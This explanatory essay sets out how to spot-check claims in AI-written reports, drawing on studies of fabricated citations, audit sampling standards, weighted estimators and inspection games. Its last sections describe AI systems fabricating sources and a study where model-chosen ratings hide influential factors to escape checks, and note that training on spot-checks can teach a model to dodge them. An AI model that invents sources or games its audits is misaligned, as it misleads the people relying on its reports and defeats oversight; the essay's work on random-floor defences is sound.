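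In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) scanned accepted papers from four computer science conferences. At several of them, apparently invented references had become more common since ChatGPT's release, and some papers had five or more. Usually, fewer than 1% of references were invented. If 1% were invented at random, only about one in 6,900 papers with 50 references would have five or more, which suggests that invented references cluster in certain papers. At two of the conferences, about one in twenty papers had at least two, but this is weaker evidence of clustering, because random errors at a 1% rate would have produced even more such papers.

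However, collections of academic papers probably exaggerate how much the officer can learn from one failure. They mix papers whose authors wrote every reference by hand with papers whose authors relied heavily on AI, and much of the clustering may come from the difference between the two groups. Ansari similarly suspects that papers with one or two invented references reflect light use of AI and the worst four reflect heavy use, but the counts alone can't confirm it. The officer already knows that an AI system wrote the whole Norvale report, so a failed check doesn't add that information.

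A document can still be mostly right even when errors cluster strongly in certain documents. Across the biomedical papers in the *Lancet* study, about one reference in 31,000 was fabricated. In a paper with one fabricated reference, any other reference had at least a 1.2% chance of being fabricated too, nearly 400 times the overall rate. But the average affected paper had 1.4 fabricated references among about 50, so around 97% of its references were not identified as fabricated.

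*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of answers to questions in Arabic, offers the best evidence that errors are often isolated. Only 22.1% of the answers with a hallucination had more than one. But an answer to a single question has much less room for a second error than a forty-paragraph report.

### What caused the error?

The averages above don't distinguish between kinds of failure, but the officer usually learns more than that a claim is wrong. Suppose the claim of a $40,000 saving fails the check, and the officer tries to find out why.

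If a study that the report cites doesn't exist, the system invented it and could have invented others, so every citation is in doubt until somebody confirms that the source exists. An invented source is also strong evidence that the report is careless, because careful reports so rarely contain one. Suppose about a third of reports are careless, and that careless reports invent the source for one claim in 50, while careful reports do so for one in 2,500. If a randomly chosen claim turns out to have an invented source, the report is about 96% likely to be careless.

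Perhaps the study exists, but the system copied the figure from the row for longer buses instead of the $31,000 in the row for Norvale's buses. The officer should then suspect every number the report took from that table. If there are six, checking them takes a few minutes. Claims from other sources are only slightly more doubtful than before, since the system might have misread another table too.

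If the saving is $40,000 in the body of the report and $4,000 in the summary, the error looks like a typo. Other claims are unlikely to be affected unless the writer calculated them from the wrong figure.

A wrong claim can also undermine the claims that depend on it. In one example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a system answered a question about "BVI noise", the noise from blade-vortex interaction in aircraft such as helicopters. It expanded BVI as "boundary value problem" and discussed the wrong kind of physics. A checker who caught only one of the later mistakes could easily take it for an isolated error, when the whole answer was based on the wrong meaning.

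Deep research systems can make the same kind of error over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* traced links between earlier and later hallucinations in the visible research logs of several systems. In Gemini's and OpenAI's logs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process. But only between 0.2% and 1.8% of the systems' planned steps built on a hallucinated claim, even on questions the researchers had chosen because they cause hallucinations. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which studied claims passing from one AI agent to the next, notes that later agents can also soften or correct a false claim. So the officer should look at the claims that depend on the saving, but shouldn't assume they are all wrong.

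Other errors come from a habit, which can affect claims that share neither a source nor a line of reasoning. The most common problem that Hagar and colleagues noticed was overconfident interpretation. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. If the Norvale report turns "Eastmere reports no cancellations" into "Eastmere had no cancellations", the officer has reason to doubt every other sentence that presents a source's claim as fact.

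Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes recorded a physical examination after a telephone consultation, when no examination could have happened. In one case the clinician had said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. One such note is a reason to doubt the examination section in every telephone consultation note, but much less reason to doubt the prescriptions.

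The same mistake can also recur word for word. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, experts reviewed 100 claims that software had accepted and found five errors. Two of the five were identical, with two different answers giving a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. The officer can find repeats like this by searching the report for the wrong figure.

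It can be hard to tell from the report alone what caused an error. Even an invented reference may have an ordinary explanation. Ansari traced one to the bibliography of an early version of another paper and suspects that the model learned it there. The officer's explanation is therefore a guess, but it can be tested. If the system copied from the wrong row, other figures from the same table will probably be off by a row too. If they are all correct, the officer needs another explanation.

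### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Under an old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, a witness who lies about one thing can be disbelieved about everything. Some academic venues now apply a similar rule to invented references. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 meeting cited works that don't exist. Software flagged the references, senior organisers confirmed each one by hand, and the conference rejected the papers. ACL argued in a statement that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document". It later decided that the papers must follow its normal resubmission process.

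Fortune (2026) reports that under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejection. But the NeurIPS board said of the 53 papers at its own conference that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since the authors may only have asked a language model to format a partly described source.

In a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) argues that the board is wrong and that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results. She accepts that honest accidents happen. A friend once gave a language model a complete list of correct references to reformat, and it added a paper that didn't exist, with the friend as one of its authors. But she thinks researchers who use these tools without checking the output either don't understand what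 errors to expect or don't prioritize accuracy. She adds that it doesn't matter how many references are false, or how likely the main conclusions are to be right.

That is why a conference's rule is a poor guide for the transport officer. A conference rejects papers partly to make future authors more careful, and a harsh rule can do that even if most of the rejected papers are sound. The officer only needs to know how likely the other claims are to be true.

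Jessica's inference about carelessness is also weaker for a report that comes straight from an AI system. An invented reference in a paper shows that its human authors didn't check it, which the reader may not have known. The officer already knows that nobody has checked the Norvale report. If a consultant had sold the report to the city with an assurance that staff had verified every source, one invented source would show that the assurance was false, and the officer would have good reason to distrust everything that depended on that assurance.

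The maxim is also unreliable as a prediction. A reader who found one bad citation in the KPMG report would have been right to expect most of the others to be bad, but the same inference about ENISA's report would have been wrong, because 466 of its 492 footnotes were fine. Invented sources justify more suspicion than other errors, especially about the remaining citations, but they don't show that the numbers in the rest of the report are false.

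### How auditors treat an odd error

People are often tempted to explain away an error they find. Almost every mistake has its own explanation, so the officer could treat each failure as a one-off and keep trusting the rest of the report.

Auditing standards limit when an auditor can treat an error found in a sample as a one-off. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the edition of the international standard on audit sampling from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the whole set. It allows for anomalies only in "extremely rare circumstances", and an auditor who wants to call an error an anomaly must do extra work to become highly certain that it doesn't affect the remaining items. The edition from Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, has the same wording.

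An auditor projects errors in a sample onto the whole unless there is evidence that they are anomalies. If the officer checks ten of the Norvale report's 280 claims at random and one fails, the projection is 28 wrong claims. That estimate is very rough, because one failure in ten is compatible with anything from 1 wrong claim to about 125, but it is still the starting point. The officer could reasonably call the failure an anomaly after confirming, for example, that the claim came from a web page that nothing else in the report relies on and that the page's owner has since corrected a mistake on it. Guessing that it was probably just a slip wouldn't be enough.

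A proven anomaly still counts as an error. The auditor can leave it out of the projection but must add its effect to the estimated total. If the $40,000 saving is wrong for a one-off reason, the other 279 claims may be fine, but the city could still lose $6 million.

The standard also requires auditors to investigate the cause of every error. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may extend the audit to every item with that feature. The standard notes that such errors may be deliberate and may point to fraud. In the Norvale report, the shared feature might be a source, a table or a dropped attribution.

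When an auditor splits items into groups, the results from one group apply only to that group. This is another reason not to project failures among risky claims onto the whole report.

The officer should probably be less strict than auditors about missing evidence. If a document is missing and no other test is suitable, the standard requires the auditor to treat the item as an error. Companies are supposed to keep their invoices, so a missing one is suspicious, but the lack of a web page about Norvale's buses usually isn't.

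### Epistemic spot checks

Readers can judge a book in a similar way, by fact-checking a sample of its claims. LessWrong, a discussion site, calls this an epistemic spot check. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger, invented it to decide whether to keep reading a book, and at first she checked a few claims from the book's early pages.

The method assumes that the sample represents the whole book, which is reasonable for a book by one author, who probably researches the tenth chapter much like the first. The assumption doesn't need to be very accurate, because a reader who wrongly abandons one book can usually find another on the same subject.

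The assumption that the checked claims represent the whole report is weaker for an AI-written report, where one chapter may rely on official statistics and the next on a manufacturer's brochure. A few claims from the opening pages represent only those pages. A random sample avoids that problem but can still miss a bad chapter. After a failed check, the officer should therefore note which chapter and source the claim came from before drawing conclusions about the other chapters.

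Van Nostrand later saw other limits in the technique. It pushes the reader towards a simple verdict of trust or distrust, favours claims that are easy to prove over important ones, and works badly for books that are seriously flawed but full of insight. In response, Van Nostrand worked out the author's main argument and looked for the facts that support it, much as the officer looks for the claims that the Norvale report's conclusions depend on.

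## How should checks be divided between risky claims and random ones?

The transport officer has ten checks to divide. Risky claims are the most likely to contain a serious error, but only random checks show how common errors are, and many of those will test trivial claims.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to divide its checks between risky cases and random ones. It audits about 15,000 tax returns a year at random to estimate how much tax people underreport, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect what people owe. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random, so they knew what each audit would find. Each method they tested picked 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and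 they repeated the experiment 20 times.

In the table, bias is how far the average estimate of underreporting was from the truth, and spread is how much the estimate varied from run to run (its standard deviation).

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
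| Highest predicted risk, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draw that favours risky returns, with weighted results | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Random audits found less than a third as much money as audits of the riskiest returns, and more than half of the random audits found almost nothing. But auditing only the riskiest returns gave a biased picture of everyone else. Making a tenth of the audits random removed more than half of that bias. The method in the last row removed nearly all of it and still found 95% as much money as auditing only the riskiest returns, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from random audits. That matters because the officer checks a report only once, and an estimate that is right on average over 20 runs can be badly wrong in one.

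### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

Suppose the officer's next report is shorter, with 20 claims that its conclusions depend on and 100 minor ones, and the officer has time for 12 checks. The officer randomly draws 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 100. Two of the 8 are wrong, and all 4 minor claims are right.

Dividing 2 failures by 12 checks gives an error rate of 17%, or 20 wrong claims in the report. That is misleading, because two thirds of the checks went to a sixth of the claims. The officer can correct for this by counting each failure as one divided by the claim's chance of selection:

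estimated errors = sum, over the failed claims, of 1 ÷ chance of selection

Each key claim had a 40% chance of being checked (8 in 20), so each error found in a key claim counts as 2.5 errors. Each minor claim had a 4% chance, so an error found in one would have counted as 25. The check found two errors in key claims and none in minor ones, so the estimate is 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 25 = 5 wrong claims out of 120, or about 4%.

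This works because, over many repeated draws, each wrong claim would count as one error on average. A wrong load-bearing claim would be drawn 40% of the time and count as 2.5 errors each time, while a wrong minor claim would be drawn 4% of the time and count as 25. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Henderson and colleagues used it for the last row of their table.

The estimate of 5 errors is much less certain than it looks. Bańka and Chudziak leave unequal chances of selection to future work, but their formula for a clean result still applies within each group. If 51 of the 100 minor claims were wrong, four random checks would all pass about 5.4% of the time, so the officer can't rule that out at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, which ignores that the officer never draws the same claim twice, puts the limit at 53% instead of 51%. Up to 10 of the 20 load-bearing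 claims could also be wrong.

If one of the four minor claims checked had been wrong, the estimate would also have been 30 errors instead of 5. Suppose that 4 of the 100 minor claims are wrong. Four checks would miss them all about 85% of the time, and the officer would estimate that there were no minor errors. Nearly all the rest of the time, the checks would find one, and the officer would estimate 25.

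The next table shows what happens if the officer divides the 12 checks differently. The last column assumes that every minor check passes.

| Load-bearing checks | Minor checks | Chance of checking any given load-bearing claim | Minor claims that could still be wrong, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 60% | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 77 |
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 51 |
| 6 | 6 | 30% | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 24 |

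The last row is roughly what 12 purely random checks would give. The first few checks of minor claims are the most informative: going from none to 4 lowers the limit by 49 claims, while going from 6 to 10 lowers it by only 14. Each one reduces the chance of checking any given load-bearing claim by the same 5 percentage points.

The best split depends on how the city will use the report. If the officer only needs to decide whether to follow its recommendation, the minor claims hardly matter, and ten or more checks should go to the claims that the recommendation depends on. If other departments will copy figures from the background chapters, an even split makes more sense. Checking eight risky claims and four random ones seems a reasonable choice for an officer who doesn't know how the report will be used.

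The weights are valid only if the officer picks claims at random within each group. If the officer instead picks the 8 load-bearing claims that look most doubtful, multiplying their failures by 2.5 will probably overestimate the number of errors. The officer should then count each failure among those 8 once and use random checks to estimate the errors in the other 112 claims. With 4 random checks, each failure would count as 28.

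Luo and colleagues faced a similar problem when they audited their own fact-checking program. Of 500 claims that the program had labelled "verified", a simple screen for numbers flagged 22 as doubtful. They reviewed all 22, plus 120 chosen at random from the other 478, and reported the two groups separately. They could also have weighted the results to get a combined figure, as the cardiology study did.

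The officer's ranges are valid even if errors cluster in one part of the report, because they rely only on the claims being drawn at random. Clustering matters more for predicting what the next report will be like, so Huang and colleagues resampled whole reports rather than single claims when they measured the uncertainty in their results.

### How small can a claim's chance be?

An audit rule sets each claim's chance of being checked. Suppose the officer's software gives one safe-looking claim among the 120 a 1% chance. If the officer draws that claim and it is wrong, it counts as 100 errors, which makes the estimate absurdly high.

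*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that such extreme weights can make targeted sampling less precise than plain random sampling. In one test, the researchers estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model to predict each person's answer. The targeted method mostly sampled people whose answers the model predicted with low confidence. The researchers had trained the model on very little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor, and the targeted method did worse than choosing people at random.

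Their remedy is to blend the two kinds of sampling. In the simplest version:

chance of selection = (1 − r) × risk-based chance + r × equal chance

Here r is the share of the budget that ignores risk. With 12 checks for 120 claims, an equal split gives each claim a 10% chance of being checked. If r is one half, the safe-looking claim's chance rises from 1% to 5.5%, and an error found there counts as about 18 errors instead of 100. No claim's chance can fall below 5%, so no error can count as more than 20. The equal part of the budget, called a random floor, gives every claim some chance of being checked whatever the writer says about it, which makes it harder for the writer to hide errors in claims that look unimportant.

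Li and colleagues choose r by estimating how good the risk scores are. With enough data, the blended result is never less precise than random or targeted sampling alone, and in the survey test it beat both. They also give the best rule for estimating an average when the risk scores are accurate. For claims that are simply right or wrong, this rule makes the chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of the chance of error, so a claim with a 20% chance of being wrong should be about twice as likely to be drawn as one with a 5% chance. The officer's formula for the value of a check favours risky claims more strongly because it is meant to prevent losses, not to estimate a rate.

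It isn't clear what minimum share of checks should be random for AI-written reports. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) includes a simulation in which a standard method of targeting uncertain cases often did best with a lot of random sampling mixed in. In the median case, three quarters of the selection weight was random. The method the paper proposes needed little mixing, so the right amount depends on how well the targeting works. The simulation estimated a statistical relationship, not an error rate, and I know of no similar test on claims from reports.

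An officer who wants to estimate an error rate and is using untested risk scores should probably make at least half of the checks random. If flagged claims fail much more often than the others over several reports, the random share can be smaller.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors start with the items that are too important to leave to random sampling. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates US company audits, directs auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error. An example is an item that could by itself contain more error than the auditor can tolerate. These items aren't part of the sample.

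The auditor projects the sample's errors only onto the items that were not examined in full, then adds any errors found in the fully examined items without scaling them up. If an error in any one of 4 of the officer's 20 most important claims could overturn the recommendation, the officer could check those 4 and divide the other 8 checks among the remaining 116 claims.

For the items they sample, many auditors use monetary-unit sampling, which treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. Suppose customers owe a company $1 million and the auditor wants 10 picks. The auditor chooses a random starting point, takes every 100,000th dollar from there, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. A $1,000 invoice has a 1% chance of being picked, a $50,000 invoice has a 50% chance, and an invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be picked.

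If the $50,000 invoice should have been $40,000, the error is $10,000, and dividing by its 50% chance of selection gives a projected error of $20,000. If the $1,000 invoice should have been $800, the error is $200, and dividing by 1% also gives $20,000. Both invoices are overstated by a fifth, so they have the same effect on the estimate. A small invoice can't distort the result the way the safe-looking claim did, because its possible overstatement shrinks in proportion to its chance of selection.

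The officer could do something similar by estimating how much money could be lost if each claim were wrong. The possible losses for the six Norvale claims in the earlier table add up to about $22 million. With three picks, the claim about the $40,000 saving would have an 82% chance of selection, and the one about the size of Eastmere's fleet about 0.3%. The result would estimate how much of the money at stake depends on wrong claims, not how many claims are wrong. However, the officer would have to estimate losses for all 280 claims, and some losses overlap. For example, the saving and the payback period put the same $6 million at risk.

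According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, the method works best when fewer than about 5% of items are wrong, overstatements are more likely than understatements, and no item has a value of zero. An invoice recorded at $10 that should be $100,000 has almost no chance of selection. A claim whose importance the officer had underestimated, such as the $8,000 figure that led the Norvale report to dismiss hybrid buses, would also have almost no chance of being checked.

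According to the PCAOB's standard, sampling recorded items can't reveal an item that is missing from the records. If the Norvale report never mentions a cheaper way to cut emissions, checking its claims won't reveal the omission, however the officer divides the checks between risky and random claims.

The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* examined the methods of seven large UK audit firms, all of which let their teams test key items before sampling the rest. The reviewers gave each firm's sample-size calculator the same case, a balance of £31.5 million with a significant risk of error and no reassurance from other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items, so an officer with 12 checks has far less evidence than an auditor would want.

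The regulator also found teams that recorded hand-picked samples as random. People who pick by hand may, for example, avoid items that are awkward to check. A random number generator would prevent this, and the officer should write down each claim's chance of selection before drawing the sample.

### How DeepFact chose its claims

Experts checked 40 claims in each report. To choose them, Huang and colleagues sorted claims into five levels of importance and gave each level a share of the checks. The shares below are the paper's example, and the last column applies them to 40 claims.

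| Level | What the claim does in the report | Share of checks | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Holds up the main thesis, which fails without it | 40% | 16 |
| 4 | Gives key support to a level 5 claim | 35% | 14 |
| 3 | Adds useful background or secondary evidence | 20% | 8 |
| 2 | Adds minor context | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | Is irrelevant, redundant or a splitting mistake | 0% | 0 |

If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, the spare checks go to the other levels. Within each level, an AI checking agent first labels every claim as supported or doubtful. Supported claims get a weight of 1 and doubtful ones a higher weight, and claims are then drawn at random in proportion to their weights. Claims labelled as supported can still be drawn, which helps because the agent makes mistakes.

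However, giving a claim three times the weight makes it less than three times as likely to end up in the sample. Suppose that level 5 has 30 claims, the agent doubts 6 of them, and each doubtful claim has three times the weight of a safe one. On the first draw, a doubtful claim is three times as likely to be picked as a safe one. Over 16 draws, it has roughly an 84% chance of selection, compared with 46% for a safe claim, because the draw runs out of doubtful claims. An officer who copied this scheme would need these overall chances to weight the results, and could estimate them by having a computer repeat the draw a few thousand times.

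Level 1 claims have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for that. This does little harm if the sorting is right, but if the hybrid-bus figure ended up in level 1, nobody would check it. Level 2 is almost as hard to judge. If it contained 100 claims, two checks that found no errors would be consistent with 77 of the claims being wrong.

The published procedure also doesn't weight the results to represent the whole report. Huang and colleagues didn't need to, because they weren't estimating error rates. An officer who wants an error rate could adapt the scheme by checking one or two level 1 claims and recording each claim's chance of selection.

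### When to check more claims

If the officer draws a new batch of claims after a check fails and disregards the earlier batch, a bad report is more likely to pass. A report with 20% of its claims wrong has about an 11% chance of passing ten random checks. If the officer allows three batches of ten and accepts the report when any batch is clean, the chance rises to about 29%.

One solution is to keep all the random results together and use a method that remains valid when they are examined repeatedly. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method. The auditor draws transactions with a chance proportional to their value, or to their value multiplied by an AI system's estimate of the error. After each check, the auditor updates the range of plausible values for the total error and stops when the range is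 narrow enough. Poor AI estimates may mean more checks, but they don't make the range invalid.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the officer wants to rule out that 10% or more of a long report's claims are wrong. The officer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each random check. If the claim is right, the money grows by one eighteenth, and if the claim is wrong, the money halves. When exactly 10% of claims are wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 19/18 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 1. When more are wrong, the officer loses money on average.

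The chance that a fair or losing game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 5%. So if the officer reaches $20, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of claims are wrong, no matter how often they looked at the results. Reaching $20 takes 56 clean checks, and every error adds about 13 more. Staking everything on each check would take only 29, but a single error would end the game. This calculation ignores that the officer never draws the same claim twice, which matters more in a short report.

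*RiLACS* (2021) applies the same idea to elections. Officials check randomly drawn ballots and can certify the result as soon as every plausible vote share gives the same winner. They can also keep checking for extra reassurance without raising the risk of certifying a wrong result.

A simpler rule with fixed numbers is enough for the report with 120 claims. Suppose the officer can tolerate up to 10 wrong claims among the 100 minor ones, and both failed claims came from the same manufacturer's brochure.

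1. **Confirm the failure.** Recheck each failed claim, then see whether the recommendation survives the corrected figures. If it doesn't, reject the recommendation, since no further sampling can rescue it.
2. **Check claims with the same source or cause.** Suppose 4 other load-bearing claims and 2 minor ones rely on the brochure. Check all 6. Count any errors as they are, without projecting them.
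3. **Finish the load-bearing claims.** The first sample suggested that about 3 of the 12 unchecked ones were wrong. Eight are left after the previous step, which is few enough to check them all.
4. **Draw fresh random claims.** Draw 20 of the minor claims that nobody has checked, and add them to the 4 from the first round. That makes 24 random checks of the 98 minor claims that don't rely on the brochure.
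5. **Stop, reject or check in full.** If all 24 are right, at most 10 of the 98 are likely to be wrong, so stop and use the corrected report. If 3 or more are wrong, the estimate is at least 12 errors, so reject the report. If 1 or 2 are wrong, the result is unclear, and the officer should check the remaining minor claims or treat them as unverified.

This would add 34 checks to the original 12. At 17 minutes each, the extra checks would take more than nine hours, so the officer may prefer to reject the report earlier. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) also lets auditors respond to an inconclusive sample by asking the company's managers to investigate the errors, look for others and correct them. The officer could likewise ask the AI system to fix the report, but the corrected version would need a new random sample, because the system may have changed claims that were right.

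## Does spot-checking still work when the writer expects it?

So far, the transport officer's choice of which claims to check has not affected the errors in the Norvale report. That could change if the officer orders a second report and warns in the prompt that someone will verify ten of its claims. The writer might then take more care with everything, or only with the claims a checker seems likely to pick.

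### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules it has some reason to break. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s. Later researchers applied it to tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

Suppose the writer gains g from a false claim that nobody catches and loses L from one that a check catches. If c is the chance that a check catches it, a false claim is worth this much to the writer on average:

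(1 − c) × g − c × L

The result is negative, so honesty pays better, when

c > g ÷ (g + L)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, the chance of catching a false claim has to be above 10% to deter the writer. An officer who recognises every false claim would have to check just over 10% of the claims at random, or about 28 of Norvale's 280. An officer who recognises 60% of them would have to check about 17%, or 47 claims.

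The officer can check only ten claims, so each has a 3.6% chance of being picked, and a false one has about a 2.1% chance of being picked and recognised as false. Honesty would be the better choice for the writer only if the loss from being caught were about 46 times the gain from going undetected.

Some false claims are also more tempting than others. If the client hopes to hear that electric buses save money, a false saving might be worth 5 to the writer instead of 1. With the same loss of 9, the threshold rises to 36%, so a checker who misses four errors in ten would need to select the claim 60% of the time. Even a checker who cares only about deterrence should therefore check claims like the saving more often than the size of Eastmere's fleet.

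### Announcing the odds

If the officer always checks the ten most important claims, the chance of catching a false claim anywhere else is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the writer from making one there. The writer can guess which claims will be checked without seeing the officer's list, because headline figures are an obvious choice. Checking only the first page, or every 28th claim, has the same weakness once the writer knows the pattern. If the officer draws claims at random, the writer can't predict which ones will be checked, even knowing the method.

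The inspector may even do better by announcing the odds of a check. If neither side commits to anything, an inspector who expects honesty has no reason to check, and a writer who expects no checks has no reason to be honest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game where, as a result, both sides act at random and the inspected party still breaks the rules some of the time.

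The result changes if the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, which game theorists call inspector leadership. The inspector can use the same odds as before, but the inspected party now obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. At those odds, the inspected party does equally well by cheating or being honest, and slightly higher odds would make honesty strictly better. Some cheating is no longer needed to keep the inspector inspecting, because the inspector has already committed to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that can raise false alarms.

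The officer has to keep checking as promised, though. After several clean reports, each check will look like a waste of time, and a writer who expects the officer to give up has no reason to stay honest. The city could guard against this by having somebody else draw the claims to check.

The officer should also be careful about revealing which checks have already happened. Suppose Norvale orders three reports, the officer picks one at random to check in full, and the writer wants to slip in a single false claim. If the writer learns after each report whether the check has happened, the writer can wait for it and then lie safely in the next report. This works two times out of three, because it fails only if the check falls on the last report.

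With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, von Stengel's formula gives the first two reports a 1 in 12 chance each of being checked and the last report a 10 in 12 chance. The writer's average gain falls from 2/3 to 1/6. If the officer can keep the check secret until all three reports are in, equal odds are enough, because a 1 in 3 chance is far above the 10% threshold.

In practice, the officer won't know the writer's gain or loss. In many of the models in Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the schedule that works best against a party determined to break the rules also keeps a deterrable party honest. In those models, the inspector can choose the schedule without knowing the payoffs, although whether it deters anyone still depends on them.

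Avenhaus and Krieger also show that deterring violations takes a larger penalty when inspections can miss them. In one of their examples, the violator gains more the longer a violation lasts, and the inspector can make one surprise visit at any of three times before a final inspection that always finds the violation. The penalty has to exceed 1.83 times the gain per period if the surprise visit never misses a violation, and 2.47 times, about a third more, if it misses 40% of them.

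### Does an AI writer lose anything?

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control, where nobody acts strategically. Whether a factory's bolts are faulty doesn't depend on whether an inspector is coming. Many errors in AI-written reports look more like faulty bolts than like lies. Copying a figure from the wrong row of a table, for example, isn't a calculated risk, so the threshold for lies doesn't apply to it.

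A threat could still encourage more care, but carelessness is much harder to deter than lying. Suppose verifying a claim takes the writer effort worth 1 and lowers its chance of being wrong from 10% to 2%. Even if the officer checks every claim and recognises every error, skipping verification adds only 8% × 9 = 0.72 to the writer's expected loss, which is less than the effort saved. The loss from a caught error would have to exceed 12.5 to make verification worthwhile, or 125 if the officer checked one claim in ten.

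It's also unclear what L would be. If the officer finds that the $40,000 saving is false and closes the window, nothing happens to the model that wrote it. If the officer asks for a correction instead, the writer loses only the false claim. Either way, L is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no partial check can deter the writer.

A loss could come from training. If a developer grades reports with spot-checks and trains the model to write more like those that score well, habits that the checks catch should become rarer, even if the model doesn't understand the threat. But this training can also teach the model to avoid the checks (see the next section). Alternatively, a prompt can describe a score and ask the model to maximise it, though there is then a loss only if the model acts on the instruction.

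People bear the clearest losses. Suppose a consultancy sells Norvale a report for $20,000 and promises a refund if the city finds an invented source. The firm could save $1,000 by not verifying the AI system's citations. If the refund is its whole loss, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 21,000, or about 4.8%.

If skipping verification leaves 14 invented sources among the 280 claims, ten random checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, or about 26% if checking an invented source exposes it only 60% of the time. Both are far above the threshold. The chance of catching a single false claim is at most 3.6%, which is below it. A refund tied to the whole report can therefore deter a shortcut that produces many errors, but with only ten checks it won't deter one deliberate lie.

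### When the writer steers the checks

An officer in a hurry might ask the system which claims matter most and check those. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or "factor", had influenced the answer.

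In one illustration, a manager must choose between a 28-year-old White man who arrives on time and a 35-year-old Black woman who arrives five minutes late but has more experience. The model picks the man. To test the model's ratings of how much each factor influenced its choice, the checker asks again with one factor changed at a time. If changing the candidates' race and gender leaves the answer the same, identity had no influence. If removing the punctuality requirement flips the answer, it had a strong influence.

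For each factor it checks, the checker tries up to three such changes. The factor's measured influence is the share of those changes that flip the answer, and the model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence. If the checker chooses factors without looking at the ratings, the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true influence. Noise in the measurement doesn't change this, because it adds the same average penalty whatever rating the model gives.

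Every test costs money, so the checker can test only some factors. One obvious rule is to test them in proportion to their ratings, but then noise in the results can make an honest rating lose more than a dishonest one. Suppose that changing a factor flips the answer half the time. Three tests can only give a flip rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest rating of 0.5 never matches the measured rate, and its average loss is about 0.083. A model that rates the factor 0 loses nothing, because the checker will never test it.

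Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that works out the most profitable ratings and ran it on measurements from 4,000 answers.

| How the checker chose factors | Rated accurately | Had influence but rated 0 | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for each rated factor tested | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Ignoring the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

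Under the rule in the first row, rating everything 0 gives the best possible score, and 0 is the correct rating for a factor with no influence. The 63.1% of ratings that were accurate were therefore very probably all for factors that didn't matter, and the program hid nearly every factor that did. The bonus led the program to inflate the same share of factors, typically to about 0.39, which supports this reading.

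When 10% of the checking budget went to factors chosen at random, regardless of their ratings, the program rated about 98% of factors accurately. This random floor encourages accurate ratings because a factor the program rates 0 may still be tested, and the program loses a full point if a test finds a hidden factor that always flips the answer. The floor comes out of the same budget, so it needs no extra checks. Two other scoring rules gave nearly the same result.

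A 10% random share of the budget won't always be enough to make honesty the better choice. If two factors each flip the answer half the time and the checker makes one test, honest ratings lose 0.083 on average, while silence loses about 0.33 whenever the random part of the budget is used. Honesty is therefore better only if more than a quarter of the budget is random. The 10% floor probably did well because most factors in the data always or never flipped the answer, so honest ratings lost little or nothing to noise. The proof compares honesty only with complete silence, and the researchers relied on simulation to rule out partly distorted ratings.

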